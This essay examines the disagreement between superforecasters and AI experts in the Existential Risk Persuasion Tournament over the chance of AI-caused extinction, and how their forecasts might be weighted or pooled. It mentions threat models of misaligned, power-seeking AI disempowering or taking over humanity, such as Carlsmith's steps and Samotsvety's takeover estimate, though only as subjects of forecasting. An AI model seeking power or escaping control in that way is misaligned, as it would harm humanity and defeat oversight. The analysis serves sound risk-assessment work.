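Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff at Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, later tried to clear up the confusion in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*. They admitted that the company's own website had added to it. They explain that the main evidence is a study led by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA manager, which covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so nobody knows where he got his figure. In Goldstein's study, the project's best method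 was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

That method drew on everyone who gave the project forecasts by survey, including superforecasters but mostly ordinary forecasters. It took each person's latest forecast, gave more weight to people with a better record, more expertise and a promising psychological profile, and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The analysts' market had no such processing and apparently little trading. The 34.7% therefore reflects the statistical processing as well as the forecasters.

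*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022) for the consultancy Arb Research, covers the study and every other comparison the consultancy could find. Forecasters trading on their own prediction market did about as well as analysts trading on theirs, but a plain average of the forecasters' answers was notably worse than the analysts' market. A commenter on the review added that analysts specialise, while the contest covered a wide range of subjects, so an authority on the Horn of Africa would be working outside their expertise when forecasting the price of the rouble.

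Good Judgment's best answer is an indirect comparison. In the contest's fourth year, a market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts the year before. Such a market would probably have beaten the analysts too, but nobody compared the two directly.

Outside intelligence analysis, technicalities and Misha_Yagudin found very little research comparing forecasters with experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts was unpublished, and in it the forecasters did about 3% better. The two reviewers suggested, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might help more in complex fields such as machine learning.

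Over longer periods, the results depend on the subject. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The generalists were not superforecasters, so this is not a direct test either. Still, the specialists did better on the subject closer to the AI question, the spread of a dangerous technology.

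This record justifies taking good forecasters as seriously as specialists on questions like IARPA's. It is too thin to justify setting the specialists aside.

### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

Some evidence comes from the XPT itself, where participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Hadshar compares the fifth of each group who predicted this best with the whole group. The table gives the median AI forecasts of the top fifths and the full groups.

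| Group | Number | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, best fifth | 16 | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, best fifth | 5 | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| All AI experts | 29 to 30 | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |

In both groups, the people who best predicted other forecasters' answers were less worried than their colleagues, so the pattern cannot come only from a difference between experts and superforecasters. The best predictors also disagreed less with each other, and the experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 falls from about 8 times the superforecasters' in the full groups to less than 3 times among them. If skill at predicting people is a sign of good judgment in general, these results favour low estimates.

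It is uncertain whether skill at reciprocal scoring is a sign of knowing more about the world. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who do well at it also forecast near-term events well, but nobody knows if this holds over decades. The 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues cannot settle the question, because it tested whether paying people to match superforecasters makes them more accurate, not whether those who match them most closely know the most.

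As a group, the superforecasters outscored the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have known how their friends think.

A related problem affects the comparison within the expert group. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. An expert who believes the risk is 0.3% might guess that superforecasters will say 0.5%, while one who believes it is 10% might guess 4%. The first is far closer to the superforecasters' actual median of 0.38%, although neither has shown any knowledge of AI. The same habit should make the first expert less accurate when predicting fellow experts' forecasts, so it may not explain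 the whole pattern. But the expert result rests on only five people, so its median is a single person's forecast.

### Whether the skill carries over to AI

The superforecasters' record is a reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3% only if their skill also applies to a very different kind of question. They showed that skill on near-term events that the question writers had judged 10% to 90% likely. Here they are forecasting a much less likely event, decades away, involving a technology without precedent.

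Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and that nobody had tested those methods on extreme risks. They think neither they nor Taleb know how rare an event must be before forecasting skill stops helping. They compare Taleb's dismissal of their work to rejecting a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still cannot see predators miles away. The XPT's question about extinction by 2100 corresponds to the distant predators in this comparison.

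Their own rough figures illustrate how hard it would be to check whether this skill holds for rare events. A superforecaster who raises the alarm before half of the events that happen will also raise it for 16% of those that don't. An ordinary forecaster who catches the same half will raise false alarms for 31%. If half of the events happen, about 76% of the superforecaster's alarms are right, against 62% of the ordinary forecaster's. If only one event in 1,000 happens, about one alarm in 320 is right, against one in 620. The superforecaster's alarms are then about twice as likely to be right if the skill holds, but testing that would require scoring many thousands of questions.

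AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters were more intelligent and open-minded, benefited from training and teamwork, and spent more time thinking and updating. All of that should help on any subject. Effort probably explains part of superforecasters' edge too. In the 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, they spent a median of two and a quarter hours on ten questions, while members of the public spent about 40 minutes. In the XPT, many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. But the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project also knew more than the others about politics, the contest's main subject. The experts presumably knew more than the superforecasters about AI.

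Superforecasters' habit of staying calm could become a handicap. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right, which Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) presents as proof of their discipline. But Good Judgment has an interest in choosing flattering examples, and the Federal Reserve sets rates about eight times a year, so anyone forecasting its decisions gets plenty of practice and feedback. Staying calm works well when the future resembles the past but poorly when the news marks a real break, and the two sides disagree about whether AI is such a break.

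Forecasters with strong records also disagree with each other, so trusting people with good records does not by itself lead to the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%. Samotsvety, another successful forecasting team, was much more worried about AI than the XPT's superforecasters. A commenter on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had more technical knowledge and had thought about AI for longer, but warned that the two groups' questions were hard to compare.

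In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts looking ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, because many were too vague to check and few included probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more direct test using the XPT's own short-run questions and found no link between participants' accuracy on them and their beliefs about long-run risk.

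## The case for giving the AI experts more weight

If skill at forecasting politics does not carry over to AI, knowledge of AI may be a better reason to trust a forecaster. People who side with the AI experts think the risk depends on how AI systems work and how fast they are improving, which can't be learned from how often similar events happened in the past. They add that many superforecasters first encountered the arguments about AI risk in 2022, and that expecting little change leads to bad forecasts when a technology breaks from its past pattern.

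### Why specialists might do better on AI than on politics

Specialists should have a bigger advantage in forecasting AI than in forecasting geopolitics. Anyone who follows the news has a rough idea of how elections and wars tend to go, and can look up how often similar governments have fallen. In 2022 few people outside the field understood AI that well, and there was no record of machines as capable as people. Companies also keep the details of their most advanced work secret, so their own employees may be best placed to predict progress, although they have a commercial interest in the subject.

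One commenter on Astral Codex Ten compared the task to forecasting what would happen after an alien spaceship landed in Vermont, when forecasters would also have to judge whether the aliens were friendly. Base rates would be little help, but nobody would be an expert on the aliens either. The AI experts have an advantage only if the systems they know are similar enough to future ones to help predict them.

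An invented numerical example illustrates the worry about expecting little change. Maya and Tom forecast 30 possible developments in one technology, and only one of them, a sudden breakthrough, happens. Maya gives each development a 3% chance. Tom, who knows the field, gives a 50% chance each to the breakthrough and two developments that never happen, and 1% to each of the other 27.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Maya | Tom |
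|---|---|---|
| The 29 developments that did not happen | 0.0009 | 0.017 |
| All 30 | 0.032 | 0.025 |

Maya's record looks about 19 times better than Tom's before the breakthrough, but Tom is ahead afterwards. A record from years without a breakthrough can therefore favour the person who would miss the most important change.

Nobody could have won the IARPA contest by always predicting no change, because many of the events in it did happen. But the contest did not test the superforecasters on a change as large as the one the AI experts feared.

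Specialists can also be too attached to the status quo. Another commenter on the blog believed that in 1935 the best physicists would have seen almost no chance of anyone building and using an atomic bomb within ten years. If that is right, their knowledge of physics did not help them foresee the bomb.

### Peter McCluskey's account

McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, described the tournament in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people take AI risk seriously. Astral Codex Ten quotes the post at length. On McCluskey's own site, Bayesian Investor Blog, the account is dated 17 July 2023, almost nine months after forecasting closed.

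After so long on LessWrong, McCluskey had mostly forgotten that intelligent people still saw the recent advances in AI as hype. Many of the superforecasters held that view, and McCluskey was not prepared to explain why AI was, if anything, underrated. Industries seldom shift quickly from decades of exaggerating their progress to understating it, but McCluskey thought the AI industry had done so.

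In 2022, McCluskey had the impression that the most general AI systems had overtaken about 10% of human thinking, up from less than 1% a decade earlier, and that the share was growing at an accelerating rate, but could not find solid evidence for this. More concrete evidence had appeared by 2023, when OpenAI seemed to be putting almost as much effort into stopping its models from doing things, such as giving out recipes for napalm, as into making them powerful.

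McCluskey's main success was with a participant who found it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causal reasoning, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had other doubts of this kind, but with 59 questions to debate, they had little time and never discussed them.

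Two findings by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) seem to conflict with this account. The superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting progress to stall, and their forecasts for AI test scores in 2030 were close to the experts'. McCluskey's explanation is that people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean. Two forecasters might both expect an AI system to get 80% on a mathematics test, but one thinks its developers tuned it for that kind of problem, while the other thinks it learned to reason. Only the second has much reason to expect its successors to be running laboratories or companies soon.

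The argument from technical knowledge is most convincing here, because past AI test scores cannot show which of the two forecasters is right. Someone who understands how developers train and test AI systems is better placed to judge.

### How much the experts knew

McCluskey's account supports giving weight to AI expertise in general more than to the XPT's AI experts. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, and felt as knowledgeable about AI risk as any of the experts in the same discussions. McCluskey thought FRI had chosen people for having a respectable publication on one of the threats, which made them more competent in their field than pundits or politicians, but perhaps not much more accurate than someone guessing at random.

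FRI's experts included established AI researchers, but McCluskey may not have met them. McCluskey saw little sign of special knowledge on either side, and so thought that many of the changes in people's forecasts might have been "the blind leading the blind". McCluskey was more impressed that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had become more worried since the tournament.

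A participant with the opposite view of the risk made a similar complaint in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, writing that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with the substantial criticisms of their position. Another commenter thought the sceptic about cause and effect had been partly right. Pearl's methods can give the size of an effect once someone has supplied a diagram of what causes what, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to learn that diagram from raw data.

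Astral Codex Ten suggests that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before. Even a clever person may not have been able to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The blog gives no estimate of how many participants this applied to, but few of the superforecasters had recently spent much time on existential risk.

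One reader objected that these arguments don't take expertise to understand. A ten-year-old can follow the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys everything else in the process, and no expert knows how anyone will build the first superintelligence. The superforecasters' unfamiliarity with the arguments is also a reason to raise their estimate only if further study would have made them more worried, and some people find an argument weaker after studying it closely.

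Some participants also doubted that everyone in the superforecaster group belonged there. One believed that FRI had counted them as a superforecaster and wrote, "I'm really not". If FRI had wrongly counted many people as superforecasters, the group's median would depend less on people with proven skill, but a few anonymous comments are not enough evidence that this happened.

The experts' numbers may not have been independent either. FRI's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates and surveys, four of which were 5%. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, and the experts' final median for extinction was 3%. The superforecasters had the same list, but their estimates ended far below the figures on it. One participant who gave about 22% suspected that the list had lowered people's estimates because they took its highest figure, 10%, as the highest reasonable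 answer.

### Knowing AI and knowing society

To kill a large part of humanity, AI would probably have to win some kind of struggle against people. Predicting such a struggle means predicting how governments, armies and companies would behave, and people who build AI models have no special training in that. On this view, the question was closer to the superforecasters' expertise than to the AI experts'.

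Joe Carlsmith's four steps to disaster draw on both kinds of knowledge. Judging whether safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones takes mainly technical knowledge, while judging whether companies will have strong incentives to use the dangerous ones anyway takes mainly knowledge of business and politics. The last step, in which such systems seek power and do enormous damage, depends on both the systems and the people trying to stop them.

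People often accuse specialists of overrating the importance of their own subject. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that this might happen because AI and an engineered virus cannot both wipe out humanity. A generalist who considers every threat will therefore lower the estimate for each, while a specialist considers only one. The reasoning is correct, but the effect is tiny at these probabilities. If other causes had a 3% chance of ending humanity first, a 3% estimate for AI would fall only to about 2.9%.

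Karger and colleagues report a finding from the tournament that is harder for the experts' supporters to explain. The strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If their alarm came from a better understanding of the technology, one might expect their forecasts for the next few years to show some of it. They could reply that today's systems are too weak to do much harm, so someone with a correct view of the danger would still make ordinary short-term forecasts.

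### Other good forecasters who were more worried

Supporters of the higher estimates can also point to the forecasting records of the Samotsvety team and Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Both estimated a higher risk from AI than the XPT's superforecasters did, and the organiser of a contest to forecast the events of 2023 singled out both for strong results.

Samotsvety (2022) published its forecasts on 9 September 2022, while the XPT was still running, so later events such as the release of ChatGPT cannot explain the difference. Almost all the forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%, though one member had expected the others to be very sceptical about such systems. According to a reader of the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 members together gave a 25% chance that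 misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, would take over by 2100.

The figures for Metaculus come from Astral Codex Ten, which found a question there very similar to the XPT's on global catastrophe.

| Forecasters | Date | Event by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June to October 2022 | AI catastrophe | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | June to October 2022 | AI catastrophe | 12% |
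| Metaculus | Summer 2022 | AI catastrophe, similar definition | 6% |
| Metaculus | July 2023 | AI catastrophe, similar definition | 15% |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | 25% |

Samotsvety's figure is about 12 times the superforecasters', but it is for an AI takeover, while theirs is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. AI could seize power without killing that many people, or cause that many deaths without seizing power, for example if terrorists used it. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before sufficiently advanced AI existed, which makes its figure slightly higher. For the two forecasts to agree, only about one takeover in 12 could involve deaths on the XPT's scale. That share seems low, so the difference between the questions probably explains only part of the gap.

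The comparison with Metaculus is closer in wording but weaker evidence about AI, because the Metaculus users were more worried about AI as part of a greater worry about disasters in general. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, users estimate the chance of a global catastrophe and then the chance that a particular threat will be the cause if one occurs. Multiplying the two gives the risk from that threat. In summer 2022, users put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 30%, against 9% for the XPT's superforecasters. The users' 6% risk from AI was a fifth of their total, while the superforecasters' 2.13% was nearly a quarter of theirs.

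By July 2023 the total had risen to 38%, and AI's share of it to about two fifths. Almost all of the increase in worry was about AI, and it followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

It is also unclear how much the site's numbers reflect good forecasting. At one point the unweighted median on these catastrophe questions was much higher than the site's weighted forecast, which gives more influence to users with better records. Perhaps the more accurate users were less worried, or perhaps the habits that help with near-term questions lead people to underestimate disasters. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of a review of 152 resolved AI questions, the site did significantly better than chance on them but worse than its average across all subjects.

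Selection is a problem here too, because Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about existential risk, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and Samotsvety shared its forecasts on forums where that worry is common. Still, someone can have a good forecasting record and give a much higher estimate of the risk.

### What the view needs to be true

The AI experts deserve more weight on extinction only if knowing about AI helps people forecast its consequences as well as its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated progress on AI tests, the superforecasters by more. But the two groups' differences over timing explain only part of their disagreement about extinction.

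A later FRI survey, on AI and the economy, suggests that differing views of AI's consequences affect forecasts more than differing views of its capabilities. Disagreement about what would follow from a given level of capability accounted for 16.1% of the variance in forecasts of economic growth in 2030, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about how capable AI would become. McCluskey, who took part in the survey, discusses the results in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026).

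McCluskey doubts that forecasts of AI's abilities can be separated from forecasts of its effects over longer periods. Economists usually assume that a new technology spreads slowly because existing firms take time to adopt it. But if AI can run new companies almost by itself, those companies could replace the old ones without waiting for them to adapt. A forecast of AI's abilities would then partly be a forecast of its effects. McCluskey expected the American economy to grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median forecast for the last five of those years was 2.5%.

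The AI experts in the survey were much closer to the superforecasters than to McCluskey. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030, they expected growth of only 5.3% in 2050. McCluskey wonders whether the industry employees who expected the largest effects were too busy to answer, since FRI had listed 2,209 people from AI companies and only 30 took part. These forecasts are also about growth rather than extinction, but they make it harder to argue that anyone who understands AI well will expect it to transform the world.

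## The case for combining the two groups' forecasts

Neither group has a record of forecasting anything like AI extinction, so someone who has to choose between 0.38% and 3% might prefer to combine them. Forecasters call this pooling, and they do it by a fixed rule, such as taking a mean or the median of several people's probabilities. Pooling has a good record on short-run questions, but on AI extinction, different rules give very different answers, and people disagree about what those answers mean.

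### Why averaging usually helps

Different people tend to make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out when their forecasts are averaged. Suppose four people guess next month's oil price at $70, $76, $85 and $93 a barrel, and it turns out to be $80. Their guesses are off by $8 on average, but their average guess, $81, is off by only $1.

For probabilities, there is even a guarantee. If two people forecast p and q, and the outcome x is 1 or 0, their Brier scores (lower is better) obey this equation:

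((p + q)/2 − x)² = ½[(p − x)² + (q − x)²] − ((p − q)/2)²

The left side is the score of the average forecast, and the right side is the average of the two people's scores minus a term that grows with their disagreement. In the earlier prime minister example, Maya's 80% scored 0.04 and Tom's 60% scored 0.16, an average of 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% would have scored 0.09. Averaging therefore does better, on average, than picking one of them at random, although Maya's own forecast did better still.

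With many forecasters, the benefit depends on how far they share the same errors. If each of n people has an error with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of their forecasts has an error with variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If 100 people's errors are independent, the variance of their average error is 1% of σ², the variance of one person's error. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, it is 50.5% of σ², so averaging the 100 forecasts reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

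The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares pooled and individual forecasts on the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. If the scores follow a bell curve, the median was more accurate than 84% of participants, but it did not beat a rule that simply extended recent trends.

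This is good evidence for pooling short-run forecasts. But an average always falls within the range of the forecasts it combines. Both groups underestimated progress on AI tests, so any average of their forecasts would also have been too low.

### Working out the pooled number

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take their arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasts. A popular alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product, which is then converted back into a probability.

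The table applies both rules to the XPT medians and to a wider disagreement from 2023, when FRI brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Hadshar reports that, by the end, the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. "Existential catastrophe" covers extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

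| Step | XPT, extinction | 2023 follow-up, existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The two medians | 0.38% and 3% | 0.12% and 20% |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **1.69%** | **10.06%** |
| The two medians as odds | 0.003815 and 0.03093 | 0.001201 and 0.25 |
| Product of the odds | 0.000118 | 0.000300 |
| Square root of the product | 0.01086 | 0.01733 |
| **Back to a probability (odds divided by 1 + odds)** | **1.07%** | **1.70%** |

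The arithmetic mean is 1.6 times the geometric mean of the odds for the XPT and 6 times for the follow-up. When two forecasts are as far apart as in the follow-up, the arithmetic mean is about half the higher one, almost regardless of the lower one. If the sceptics had said 0.0012%, a hundredth of their actual forecast, the arithmetic mean would have dropped only from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean of the odds would have fallen from 1.70% to 0.17%.

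Taking the median of everyone's forecasts doesn't avoid this choice, because it gives the larger group control of the answer. In the XPT, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction by 2100. If everyone had given their own group's median, the median of all 117 answers would be 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure. If FRI had recruited 29 superforecasters and 88 AI experts, it would be 3%, the experts' figure, even though neither group's forecasts had changed. With equal numbers, it would be halfway between the two, and adding one superforecaster would bring it back down to 0.38%.

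The real answers overlap more than those in the simplified example, but the median still depends on how many people were recruited to each group. Even if all 29 experts had given higher answers than every superforecaster, the median would have been a superforecaster's answer, the 59th lowest of the 88. An arithmetic mean over individuals also depends on recruitment. In the simplified example, it would be 1.03%, while a mean that weights the two groups equally would be 1.69%. FRI chose the group sizes for practical reasons unrelated to how much each group knows.

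### Which rule suits which purpose

For decisions about losses, the arithmetic mean is the right way to combine the forecasts if one group's probability is correct and each group is equally likely to be right. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is about 30 million at a probability of 0.38% and 240 million at 3%. Someone who gives each group an even chance of being right should expect the average, about 135 million deaths, which corresponds to a probability of 1.69%. The geometric mean of the odds would underestimate the expected deaths, at about 86 million.

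If the chance that the experts are right is w instead of one half, and a disaster would cause a loss L, the expected loss is

L × [w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%]

The expression in brackets is still an arithmetic mean, but with unequal weights. This is one of the main arguments of the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Averaging log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The post argues that when the stakes are high, the possibility that the more worried expert has good reasons should matter much more than whether the other expert says 0.01% or 0.0000001%.

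The post also points out that the geometric mean can produce probabilities that do not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each outcome should be one third, but the geometric mean of the odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling the three numbers fixes this, but the pooled probability of A then depends on whether anyone asked about B and C.

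This flaw is minor for the XPT. Pooling the two groups' medians for an AI catastrophe gives 5.17%. Pooling their medians for extinction and for catastrophe short of extinction separately, then adding the results, gives 5.10%.

The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether one pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both groups in the 2023 follow-up saw an AI system do something alarming and agreed that it multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 10. The sceptics' forecast would rise from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the concerned group's from 20% to 71%. The geometric mean gives 14.8% in either order, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 36% if one pools after the update and 53% if one pools before it.

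The geometric mean of odds also tends to forecast better. A commenter on the post cites Metaculus results in which medians and averages of log odds, which are equivalent to geometric means of odds, consistently beat averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. The same commenter simulated experts who had watched one process for different lengths of time. Those who had watched longer tended to give more extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean gave those forecasts more influence.

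Whether that applies to AI risk depends on why the sceptics' numbers are so low. The post describes two people who forecast the exact results of 20 coin tosses. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second forecast looks more moderate, but only the second person is claiming to know something unusual. Many superforecasters began with base rates and stayed close to them, so a forecast of 0.12% may reflect a low starting point rather than strong evidence for safety. If so, the forecast shouldn't get extra weight for being extreme.

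Another commenter used a lottery example to show the opposite danger. Nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make lottery tickets a good investment. Someone replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and give tiny probabilities, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The probabilities could be identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the probabilities can distinguish them.

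Sometimes the best combined forecast even lies outside the range of the individual forecasts. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, each one's evidence has divided the odds by 3. Together, the evidence divides the odds by 9, so the combined probability should be 10%. If they had instead started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the combined probability should be 50%. Pooling the XPT groups properly would therefore require knowing what each person believed at the start and how much of their evidence they had in common, and nobody has that information.

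The median is the safest of these rules for summarising a large group. The geometric mean of the odds falls to zero if one person answers zero, as at least one superforecaster did on extinction by 2030, and one very high answer can pull up the arithmetic mean. The median is therefore a sensible choice for FRI's results within each group, but a poor way to settle a dispute between two groups.

### Two clusters and shared mistakes

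A pooled forecast may not match anyone's view. A forecast of 10% is more than 80 times too high if the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up were right, and half of what it should be if the concerned group was right. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. No obvious theory between these two would lead someone to 10%.

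A combined forecast also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. An estimate of about 10% could come from 22 people who all think the risk is 10%, or from 11 who say 0.12% and 11 who say 20%. More discussion would probably change little in the first case. In the second, finding out which half is right would move the estimate a long way, so research is worth much more.

A more serious difficulty is that errors within each group are probably not independent. Members of each group tended to share social circles and background reading, and they saw their teammates' reasoning before giving their final forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it reported that participants' forecasts of different risks were highly correlated, so people who were unusually worried about AI tended to be unusually worried about other threats too. Some of the disagreement about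 AI may therefore come from people's general outlook on disasters, and if an outlook is mistaken, adding more forecasters who share it will not correct the error.

Pooling two groups' forecasts can still reduce error if their biases run in opposite directions. If selection made the experts too worried and a habit of expecting little change made the superforecasters too calm, the truth would lie somewhere between their forecasts. But that would justify only a broad range, and would not show whether the truth was closest to 1.07%, 1.69% or 2.5%.

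### Decisions need some weighting anyway

People who refuse to combine the two groups' forecasts still have to make decisions, and those decisions imply some weight on each group. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) gives a real example, although it concerns engineered viruses instead of AI. Clancy, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked whether philanthropists should pay for projects that speed up science. Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science could also let terrorists design deadly viruses sooner.

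Clancy treated the XPT's forecasts as the best available and converted them into yearly risks. If one ignores the possibility that civilisation might end, faster science is worth having whichever group is right. Once extinction is included, the answer can depend on which group one believes, because the experts' yearly extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, people who accept the experts' forecasts should oppose faster science if they value humanity's long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare, while people who accept the superforecasters' forecasts would have to value the future enormously to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

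A rough calculation shows how much the pooling rule would matter here. Suppose the break-even value of the future is inversely proportional to the risk. It would then be 100 years of present welfare with the experts' forecasts and 14,000 with the superforecasters'. Pooling the two risks with equal weights would give a break-even value of about 200 years using the arithmetic mean and about 1,200 using the geometric mean. A philanthropist who valued the future at 500 years would refuse the grant using the arithmetic mean and approve it using the geometric mean.

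For AI, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay from 2026, does the weighting in public. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability that AI will bring about humanity's ruin. The writer's own reasoning led to 42.22%, while superforecasters in a recent FRI survey had given a 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The writer gave the superforecasters a weight of 60%:

0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

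A year earlier, the writer had given the superforecasters' forecasts a weight of 80%. With the new figures, that weight would give a combined forecast of about 9%. Keeping the weight at 60% but averaging log odds would give about 4.9%. The writer concedes that the weight and the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds are both largely arbitrary. The two decimal places in the essay's title are therefore meaningless, but readers who disagree with the result can see which step to change.

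### Whether an outsider must defer

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, faced the same problem when the XPT's results came out in 2023. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's median. He usually disagrees with official experts because he thinks they have bad incentives or a poor grasp of statistics and prediction. Neither reason seemed to apply to the XPT, which combined specialists with some of the best forecasters in the world.

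Alexander describes two theories of how people should respond when experts disagree with them. On the Inside View, they should consider the disagreement and then report whatever probability still seems right. On the Outside View, they should consider how other people who reject expert opinion look to them. Most of us wish that people who deny the moon landings or distrust COVID-19 vaccines would ignore their own reasoning and trust the experts, and it would be hypocritical to ask this of them but refuse to do it ourselves.

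One compromise is to keep thinking about the Outside View until one's own sense of the probability changes. Another is to act on the experts' estimate but keep reporting one's own, which prevents double counting. If Alexander moved his estimate towards the XPT's and a reader then averaged the two, the reader would count the XPT's forecast twice.

Alexander eventually lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%. McCluskey's account of the tournament kept him from lowering it further. The experts had seemed persuasive when Alexander knew neither their names nor their expertise, but the arguments McCluskey described were ones he had already heard and rejected. Treating his new estimate as a weighted average of 33% and the XPT's arithmetic mean of 1.69% gives the tournament a weight of about 26% to 42%. The weight is only 10% to 18% when calculated in log odds with the XPT's geometric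 mean.

The moon landing comparison seems to me a weak guide to the XPT, because it relies on experts who agree with one another and whose field has a long record of checked results.

The XPT's two groups gave median forecasts that differed by a factor of eight, and nobody has ever checked a forecast of extinction against the outcome. An outsider who wants to defer to the groups must first decide how to weight them, which takes some judgment about AI. But no weighting of the two medians would produce Alexander's 33%, which is 11 times the higher one. Someone that far above both groups needs a reason to think that both made the same mistake. One possible reason is that the participants were unfamiliar with the arguments.

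Alexander also jokes that the superforecasters and experts, by refusing to defer to each other, set an example of stubbornness for everyone else to follow.

### What both groups would spend money on

Some decisions may not need an agreed probability. FRI surveyed the participants before and after the tournament about how they would divide resources among the different threats. According to Hadshar, it asked them to allocate:

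- an additional $10,000
- the time of 100 new researchers, assumed to be able to work in many fields
- $50 billion, in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes

In both surveys, both groups gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000, the new researchers and the $50 billion, with one exception. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear war and the second largest to AI.

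Hadshar's explanation is that the first two questions are about adding to current spending, while the third starts from zero. The superforecasters may have thought nuclear war deserved more money overall but AI was more neglected. This would fit their higher forecast for a nuclear catastrophe.

A funder dividing a small sum among these threats could therefore favour AI without deciding between 0.38% and 3%. But the participants only ranked the threats against each other. They did not say how much society should spend on all of them together, or whether AI safety should come before schools and hospitals. Hadshar adds that the size of the risk makes no difference if nothing can reduce it, and that personal fit may matter more than any of these forecasts for someone choosing a career.

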